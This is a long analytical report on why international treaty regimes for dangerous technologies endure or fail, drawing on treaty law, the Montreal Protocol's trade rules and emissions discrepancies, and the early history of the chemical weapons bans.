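# What makes international regimes for dangerous technologies durable over decades

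## What it means for a treaty regime to last

States have tried to restrain dangerous technologies by agreement since at least the nineteenth century. In 1868 a group of governments renounced exploding bullets, and in 1899 another group renounced bullets that expand in the body. Five naval powers capped their fleets in 1922. Later treaties dealt with poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear weapons, missiles, landmines and the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some of these agreements still bind nearly every country. Others have lapsed or lost a main party, and a few have stayed legally in force while member governments kept making what they had promised not to make.

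### Regimes and three measures of durability

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives political scientists' standard definition of a regime: the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. For a dangerous technology, the regime is the treaty plus everything that carries it out, including the organisation that employs the inspectors, the meetings at which parties revise the rules, the national laws that bind companies, and each side's belief that the others will keep the bargain. A regime may contain several treaties or, as *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) points out, none. A norm, or shared expectation about acceptable conduct, can exist without a treaty and outlast one.

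The expectations separate a regime from a passing deal. Krasner's collection gives the example of the Korean War, in which each side left certain sanctuaries unbombed. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this was not a regime, because the restraint rested on short-term calculation and would change when the calculation did. Susan Strange, the sceptic among the contributors, thought that all so-called regimes were like this and would give way once bargaining power or perceived national interest shifted. If she was right, the design of a treaty matters very little, and a regime's long life shows only that the interests behind it have lasted.

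Krasner also distinguishes change within a regime from change of the regime itself. In the first, parties alter rules and procedures but keep the underlying principles. If they abandon the principles, the regime has disappeared or been replaced. A regime can also weaken when practice drifts away from its rules. His example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who work under diplomatic cover weaken that regime, but by hiding what they do, they concede its principle. When groups seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval, they challenged the principle itself.

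With this in hand, "durable" can mean at least three things. Formal survival means that the treaty is still legally in force and its main parties have not left; anyone can check this with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Observance means that the parties do what the treaty requires. Effect is the difference that the treaty makes compared with what states would have done without it. They come apart in every direction:

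- Survival without observance: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was in force when Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 per cent heavier than they announced, according to figures in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*
- Observance without survival: the first Soviet-American limit on missile launchers expired in 1977, and both governments said that they would go on respecting it.
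- Observance without effect: for most of their history the whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so that compliance was close to perfect (at least on paper, since the Soviet Union falsified its figures) and almost nothing changed.

A rule can also affect behaviour when people do not fully comply with it. Raustiala gives the example of speed limits, which most drivers exceed by a comfortable margin. When the US state of Montana dropped its daytime limit in the 1990s, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. The limit had been restraining extreme speeds even though hardly anyone obeyed it exactly.

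Effect is the most important measure and the hardest to assess, because assessing it means guessing what would have happened without the treaty. Compliance can be accidental. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states met many of their pollution targets because their factories had stopped running. Success also depends on what a treaty was for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (removing weapons that reward a first strike) and advantage over a rival. The Washington treaty served more than one of these aims. Its limits on battleships and fortified bases were meant to make attack across the Pacific difficult, but Britain and the United States also imposed a ten-to-six ratio on Japan that favored them. One party may therefore consider a treaty a success while another comes to feel trapped by it.

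### How regimes fail

A treaty regime fails most plainly when its treaty expires. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026. A regime can also end when a party lawfully withdraws, as the United States did in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted missile defences. In both cases, the regime ends on a publicly known date.

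A state that violates a treaty without withdrawing is harder to notice, because it stays on the list of members and keeps the benefits of membership, including the other parties' restraint. Technology can also make a treaty's rules irrelevant without anyone breaking them. The Soviet-American interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers but left both sides largely free to improve the missiles. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so the number of launchers was no longer a good measure of the danger. Some rules do not fit the technology from the start. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey by a Washington think tank, describes how early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities broke down once commanders found how hard it was to use the weapons within those limits.

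One of the four routes often leads to another. A violation by one party may prompt the lawful withdrawal of another, and a new weapon can give a government reason to let a treaty lapse. The depositary's records show expiry and withdrawal but not violations or new weapons, so counting the treaties still in force overstates how well they have lasted.

### How a treaty legally ends

The general rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since January 1980 (British text from the UK foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' consistent practice. Under the Convention, parties must perform a treaty in good faith while it is in force (Article 26), and they may end or leave it only as the treaty or the Convention allows (Article 42).

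The treaty itself usually sets out how it can end or how a party can leave. It may have a fixed term, like New START, or a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice. Withdrawal clauses are pervasive, as the legal scholar Laurence Helfer observed in *Exiting Treaties*, and they differ widely in how hard they make it to leave. A member of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time. The Paris climate agreement barred parties from giving notice for its first three years and then required them to wait a year after giving it. A state that quits the Energy Charter Treaty must keep honoring its obligations to existing investments for another twenty years.

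Arms treaties commonly put a condition on withdrawal. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the ABM Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must state what those events are. Because the withdrawing party decides whether the condition is met, in effect it only has to explain itself publicly. Others can still refuse to accept the withdrawal as legitimate, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites North Korea's departure from the NPT as an example.

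The notice periods for withdrawal are not especially long. The NPT's is three months, which is shorter than most: Finke, drawing on an earlier study of 86 international agreements, places a four-month period at the 28th percentile. Whether three months is enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a party needs to get from compliance to the forbidden capability. If breakout takes years, the other parties can still react after the notice period ends, but if a state has shortened it by preparing while still a member, they may have little more than the three months.

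The usual explanation for including a withdrawal clause in a treaty meant to last is that states join more readily when they can leave. The working paper *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the clause as insurance against other states leaving or outside conditions changing, and long notice periods as a check on sudden opportunism. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, lists as legal limits on leaving a presumption against quitting only part of a treaty and a state's continuing responsibility for violations it committed before its exit took effect. Leaving also does not cancel a state's duties under customary law (Article 43), so a government that left the chemical weapons treaty would still have no right to use poison gas.

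Almost no treaty contains a test for when it has served its purpose. Finke examined the terms of the main nuclear, biological and environmental agreements, along with the Washington treaty, and found provisions for individual states to withdraw but no criteria for ending any of the treaties as a whole.

Where the treaty is silent, or a government does not want to use its clause, the Convention has four articles that matter here.

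Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all consent. This is easy enough for two states, but when a treaty has more than a hundred parties, any one of them can prevent it by objecting.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Such treaties are therefore harder to leave than most treaties with an exit clause.

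Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured party may terminate or suspend it. If there are more parties, the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes every party's position, as is probably true of a disarmament treaty.

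Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state that caused the change through its own breach cannot invoke the article. Arms treaty negotiators know that weapons improve, so a government would struggle to argue that ordinary technical progress was unforeseen.

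A party that relies on breach or changed circumstances to leave or suspend a treaty must notify the others, normally wait three months, and seek a settlement if anybody objects (Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). A withdrawal clause is much easier to use. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. It suspended its own obligations and also gave six months' notice under the withdrawal clause. The treaty ended when that notice expired.

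### Depth

A treaty can survive for forty years, with every party keeping it, and still achieve nothing if it lacks depth. Downs and colleagues define depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Downs and colleagues were arguing with a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Its members had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most lapses come from ambiguous texts, weak administrations or economic change. They concluded that help and consultation work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not this conclusion. They compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and decides that rehearsal is useless. She misses that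 those orchestras had switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break.

The arms control record gives this some support. SALT II, the Soviet-American agreement of 1979, allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40 per cent by 1985, which was close to what both sides planned. Specialists agree that the Washington treaty was the most ambitious arms control treaty of its kind, and it also had the most compliance problems. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty are evidence on the other side, since they cut deeply and contained no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be shallower than they look, because the baseline is the plans of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. The reply is fair, but a treaty's depth remains open to argument because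 the baseline can be either the situation at signature or a projection of the earlier trend, and neither is quite what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues even suspect the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, of being shallow, because most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification.

Depth also differs between the parties to one treaty. Raustiala notes that the NPT obliges many states to do what they are already doing, which is not building nuclear weapons. For a state with a hostile neighbour and a capable nuclear industry, the same obligation may be a heavy sacrifice. A promise that was easy to keep in a quiet decade may also become hard to keep when a threat appears or the technology improves. A long period of easy compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty will last under strain. Why some treaties last when they are no longer in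 every party's immediate interest is a question for the comparison of cases.

Shallow treaties can still be useful, because they may help prepare the way for others, as CNAS suggests the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. But they are poor evidence that states will keep a promise that requires giving up something they value.

### What the treaties restrict, and why these cases

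Restrictions apply at different stages of a technology's life. A ban on use still lets states own the weapon. It is tested mainly in war, when a breach is often obvious and the main deterrent, in CNAS's view, is fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind. CNAS counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, partly because it is narrow and still allows armies to dazzle opponents temporarily.

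Bans on possession also cover development, production and stockpiling. A breach happens in peacetime, possibly in secret, so these bans depend heavily on verification, the checking of compliance by inspectors, sensors or other parties. However, a state that has destroyed its stocks and factories needs time to rebuild them. Numerical limits leave each side with the weapon, the factories and the expertise, and they tend to cause disputes over ratios and what to count. A production phase-out reduces output of a commercial product on a set schedule. This gives firms time to find substitutes, and once they have converted their plants, they have little reason to return to the old product.

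Among this report's cases, the Montreal Protocol is a phase-out of commercial products rather than weapons. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both ban possession, but only the chemical one has an international inspectorate, so the pair is the nearest thing in the field to a controlled comparison. The NPT has lasted even though it allows some members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to have them. The limits between rival great powers, from the Washington Naval Treaty to New START, involved few parties and often close verification, and most of them have ended. The Mine Ban Treaty has wide membership but lacks several of the largest military powers. Some of its European parties left in 2025 and 2026 after more than a decade, which offers a rare chance to study a possession ban under strain.

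## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone in the stratosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. None has withdrawn, and governments have tightened its terms many times. Compliance is very good according to governments' reports, but since 2018 scientists have found two large discrepancies between those reports and measurements of the atmosphere.

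### From no cuts to full phase-outs

The Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research, exchange data and negotiate protocols, but did not commit to any cuts in ozone-depleting substances. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere, but the United States and the European Community still disagreed about how to restrict them. Two months after the signing, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica.

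The 1987 Protocol covered eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons (used in fire extinguishers). Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. For halons, they accepted only a freeze. The British text, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore calculate it from the records of a few chemical plants and ports, without measuring leaks from individual refrigerators.

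| Meeting | Main decisions (dates for industrialised countries) |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs and halons by 2000; three more groups of chemicals; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994; first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the transitional substitutes, and on the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Vienna, 1995 | An end date for methyl bromide |
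| Montreal, 1997 | An earlier end date for methyl bromide, 2005; compulsory licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on HCFC production as well as consumption |
| Montreal, 2007 | End of HCFCs about ten years earlier |
| Kigali, 2016 | Reductions in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave ozone alone but warm the climate |

The Montreal Protocol began with half-measures, but that mattered less than the parties' ability to revise them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office in Nairobi, the parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

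The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full volume is due at the end of the year.

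The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that NOAA and NASA researchers attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. One of them, Paul Newman, estimated that if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger than the 10.5 million it reached. That comparison comes closer to measuring the treaty's effect than the size of the hole does, but it doesn't show how far emissions would have fallen without a treaty.

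### How parties revise the rules and share the cost

Parties can change the Protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment tightens or reschedules limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries present. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the depositary circulates it. Adding a chemical or a new kind of duty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

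Adjustments let the Protocol tighten its limits without a new ratification, a requirement that stops many treaties from keeping up with technology. If every tightening needed ratification, the slowest governments would stay on the old limits for years, and the others would hesitate to move ahead of them. Under Article 2(9), a government accepts in advance that a majority may tighten its obligations. It can leave by giving a year's notice, but only once four years have passed since it took on the CFC limits. A government that strongly objects to an adjustment must therefore either accept it or leave the whole treaty.

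Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the original chemicals qualify for a grace period under Article 5. For CFCs, this gave them until 2010, ten years after the phase-out date agreed in London for industrialised countries. Industrialised countries later brought their own date forward to 1996, which widened the gap to fourteen years. The grace period did not satisfy China and India, which stayed out in 1987 because they expected to need cheap refrigeration and did not want to pay for a problem that others had caused. The London meeting therefore set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of converting a factory or buying a substitute. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and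 India in 1992. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on the fund's executive committee, so donors cannot run it alone.

Underfunding can also weaken developing countries' legal obligation to comply. The parties acknowledged in Article 5 that these countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised finance and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the others may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the case.

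The parties rely on standing panels for expert advice on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) draws many of its experts from industry. The committee that prepared TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), on emissions of one HFC, included staff of the chemical producers Chemours, AGC and Koura, along with academics and officials. Industry experts know which substitutes work and what a conversion costs, but their employers also have products to sell. This arrangement lets negotiators check a company's claim that a deadline is impossible against the judgement of its competitors.

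The treaty also allows exemptions. Parties can permit continued production for essential uses, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers until other propellants were ready. Farmers could apply for critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. A broader exemption covers feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals. In principle feedstocks never reach the air, but the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

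When a country misses a target, another party, the secretariat or the country itself can refer the case to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. The committee usually negotiates a plan with dates, and the parties to the treaty can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's treaty rights, including trading rights. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties supported international funding for Russia's conversion to substitutes, on conditions that included limits on its CFC exports. Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000. Scholars of the managerial school, who prefer assistance to punishment, can claim this as a success, though it took four extra years and Russia faced a threat to its trade as well as receiving money.

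### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

None of this fully explains why a country would join. Every country benefits when others protect the ozone layer, whether or not it contributes, and most countries are too small for their own cuts to change much. So the usual prediction is that many will leave the work to others.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties changed this calculation. The 1987 text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and industrialised countries could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their consumption, so the exports counted against their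 own allowances. The parties were also to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-parties. Later amendments, included in the Secretariat's current text, extended the import ban to more groups of chemicals.

Suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country 10 units. Without trade restrictions, the country saves that amount by staying out of the treaty, whether the treaty has five members or 150. Its own emissions make almost no difference to the ozone above it, so it stays out, and if all countries are alike, the others do too.

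Now suppose that each member refuses to trade with the outsider and that each refusal costs it 0.2. With *n* members, staying out saves 10 and costs 0.2*n*, so the gain from joining is

0.2*n* − 10.

Suppose joining a treaty costs a country 10 units, and staying out costs it 0.2 units in lost trade for each member. With 20 members, an outsider loses 4 units and still does better by staying out. With 50 members it loses 10 and is indifferent, and with more than 50 it does better by joining. The loss from staying out reaches 20 units with 100 members, and would be 39.4 if all 197 other parties to the Montreal Protocol were members.

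There are now two stable outcomes, nobody joining and everybody joining, because in either case no country gains by switching alone. Enough countries need to join to pass the tipping point between these outcomes, after which the rest gain by joining too. This is a much easier problem than free-riding, where each country is tempted to stay out however many others join. A government may agree to join on condition that enough others do, and a treaty can include that condition. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

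It makes sense to use consumption rather than the number of states because countries differ. A country that can switch at a cost of only 2 joins once there are more than ten members, while a country facing a cost of 20 waits for more than 100. Early joiners with low costs can lead the next group to join. A large market such as the United States also has the same effect as many small ones, since losing access to it may cost an exporter far more than 0.2.

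Barrett's argument also requires the threat to be credible. A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that they will carry it out. But the parties had their own reason to enforce this one. If they had allowed CFC imports from non-parties, production would have moved there, and their own firms would have lost business with no benefit to the ozone layer. The rule also let the parties keep trading with a country that stayed outside for other reasons, if they found that it was meeting the limits anyway. Once nearly every country has joined, the rule is easy to keep because there is hardly anyone left to punish.

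The same arithmetic applies to leaving, which is what matters for durability. In the example, a government that quits a treaty of 198 members saves 10 and loses 39.4. Leaving would benefit a government only if about three-quarters of the members left together. A treaty without such a rule has no comparable barrier to leaving, and one departure does not increase the loss from the next.

The rule's effect is harder to establish. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) cites South Korea, which produced its own CFCs and exported many manufactured goods, as a country for which the trade measures mattered. But the first import bans and the Multilateral Fund both date from 1990, and membership rose quickly afterwards. A government that joined in 1992 would have avoided the bans and gained access to funding, so the dates alone cannot show how much each incentive mattered.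 The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted trade restrictions too. *non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a policy brief on plastics, recommends that negotiators consider a complete import ban against states that stay out of a plastics treaty.

The trade rule penalises states that stay outside the protocol, but a member whose factories break the rules keeps its trading rights unless the other parties find out and agree to suspend them.

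### The CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11, once common in refrigeration and insulating foam, showed how a breach can happen even in a treaty that every country has joined. All parties were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Its concentration in the air should have fallen slightly faster each year as old foam and equipment had less of it left to leak.

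In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11, measured at remote stations, had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain part of the slowdown, perhaps enough to halve the estimated rise, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a widening difference means a northern source. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

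The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached Chinese foam manufacturers that summer, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which was becoming scarce as its own phase-out advanced. The parties asked for a technical inquiry, and the resulting report, TEAP (2019), found that leaks from old equipment could not account for the unexpected emissions and that newly produced CFC-11 for foam was the most likely cause.

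Atmospheric measurements also located much of the source. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which often receive air from the Chinese mainland. They combined short spikes in the readings with wind models to estimate that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because no station was placed to detect it.

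The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Two studies in 2021 reported that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, roughly the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

The episode is good evidence that independent measurement can restore compliance. Scientists discovered the breach without factory inspections, and the government responded within about a year after they showed its approximate location. But they did not publish the rise until about six years after it began, even though the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, which makes it unusually easy to monitor. Tracing the source also depended on luck. If the factories had been in a region with no station downwind, scientists would have known little more than that someone in the northern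 hemisphere was cheating.

Some firms can still have reason to return to an old product after they have converted. Small foam-makers could switch back using the same equipment, and when the treaty raised the price of the substitute, it also created a market for the banned chemical.

### HFCs under the Kigali Amendment

HFCs became common because they replaced CFCs and HCFCs without harming ozone. But many HFCs are very strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In this sense, the treaty had helped to create the problem. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the parties also use the treaty to solve it, and the negotiations ended with the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

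The amendment calls for a phase-down, which leaves room for some permanent use. Its limits weight each gas by its warming effect. Industrialised countries must cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group that includes India has more time. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) gives India's schedule as a freeze in 2028, a 10 per cent cut in 2032 and an 85 per cent cut in 2047. The amendment therefore keeps the old grace period but divides countries into finer groups.

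The main HFC reductions are going fairly well. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their initial targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Without the amendment, it says, annual emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It projects that full implementation would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, while the range in the 2022 assessment starts at 0.3°C. These estimates depend on a projection of HFC use without the amendment, and most of the required cuts are still to come.

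By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 others include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Algeria. Trade restrictions against non-parties to the amendment start only in 2033, so the 176 ratified years before the restrictions could hurt them. They may have done so partly in anticipation of the restrictions, or for the funding. Whether the other 22 ratify as 2033 approaches will be a useful test of Barrett's argument, since this time the fund has been available from the start and only the trade penalty will change.

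Funding has become less certain. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, TEAP estimated needs of $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as adequate, though it is 57 per cent of TEAP's lowest estimate. If TEAP is right, some developing countries will have grounds to use the Article 5 procedure for declaring that they cannot keep to the schedule.

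The worse discrepancy concerns HFC-23. It is mostly an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22, an old refrigerant that is also a feedstock for plastics such as Teflon. Production of HCFC-22 for feedstock is exempt from the phase-out and has been growing in developing countries. One tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, and it stays in the air for 222 years, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. Parties to the amendment have had to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable" since 2020, or since they ratified the amendment if that was later.

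Governments say that their factories destroy or reuse nearly all the HFC-23 they generate. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), they reported 23,809 tonnes generated and 1,003 tonnes emitted in 2024, or about 4 per cent. TEAP estimates that other known industrial sources emitted another 500 to 2,500 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements imply emissions of about 14,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. This is more than half of the HFC-23 that factories reported generating, and has the same warming effect as about 207 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

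Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) found in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* that reports and measurements agreed well for about twenty years before 2015, then diverged as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. Emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes in 2018–2019 and have since fallen, so some of the reported destruction is probably real. Known uncertainties in the measurements are much too small to explain the gap, and reactions of other gases in the atmosphere produce at most about 220 tonnes of the gas a year.

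Eastern China again accounts for the largest share of the global gap that can be traced to a region. Montzka and colleagues estimated its emissions in 2023 at 5,600 tonnes, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference explains about 40 per cent of the gap. Together, the regional estimates cover only 43 per cent of global emissions, even though they come from countries responsible for 93 per cent of reported HFC-23 generation. Some of the missing gas may come from parts of those countries that the stations do not cover, such as western China. Some may come from countries without regional estimates, including India, Russia and the United States, or from plants that under-report how much they generate. Better coverage would help distinguish these explanations.

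The parties have so far done less than they did about CFC-11. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting they encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on the terms for hosting new monitoring stations, and they postponed proposals on licensing and illegal trade to 2027. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the existing network for tracking ozone is shrinking, and that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to follow the long-term recovery is disappearing. The phrase "to the extent practicable" also makes it difficult to say that a government has broken the rule rather than misreported its emissions, whereas any unreported production of CFC-11 for foam was plainly illegal.

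### Was it an easy case?

The Montreal Protocol may have lasted because the problem was easy. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the large ones could sell the replacements. Cass Sunstein reported in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits to the country at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer cancers. The United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by acting alone, so the largest consumer of CFCs had no incentive to free-ride. These figures also give some support to the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that the early treaty required little of its leading members.

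DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In early March 1988, about six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making them. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) argues that the treaty and its technology panels sped up the search for substitutes, which then made tighter limits possible. Industry's interest in phasing out CFCs was therefore partly a result of the treaty. A company that has invested in a replacement wants governments to enforce the ban on the old product, which is a good reason to expect a regime to grow stronger with age.

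The American estimate is also a poor guide to countries such as China and India, whose governments expected large costs from giving up a cheap technology. They joined after the London meeting had changed the terms. The treaty required a bigger change from them than from the United States, so the grace period and the fund mattered for their participation.

Methyl bromide better shows what happens when substitutes are poor. American strawberry and tomato growers disliked the alternatives, and in 2005, when the phase-out took effect, the United States obtained exemptions for about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions then shrank over about a decade. The regime survived by allowing temporary exemptions, which a treaty with only a fixed deadline could not have done.

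Companies have no substitute for HFC-23 to sell, and destroying it costs money without producing anything customers want, so the commercial interest that helped with CFCs is missing. For some years, the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market created such an interest by giving factories in developing countries saleable credits for the HFC-23 they destroyed. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013, and the gap between reports and measurements opened in 2015. The timing does not prove a connection, but it fits the objection rather well, since compliance with the treaty is weakest where no company profits from it.

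## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 have nearly the same members and nearly the same central rule, that no state may make or keep these weapons. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Neither treaty is known to have lost a party, although both let a party leave on about three months' notice. Each has had members that cheated on a large scale. Inspectors affected how much other members learned about the cheating and what they could do about it, but it is much harder to show that inspectors affected whether any state left.

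### The early bans on use

Governments first banned poison gas before any army had an effective gas weapon. In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no reason to think gas was crueller than a torpedo that drowns a ship's crew.

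In April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders pointed out that the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases covered only projectiles, and that French soldiers had already used tear gas. This defence was weak because the Hague rules on land warfare also banned poison, but no one could enforce either rule. Britain retaliated with chlorine within five months, and both sides then turned to gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million.

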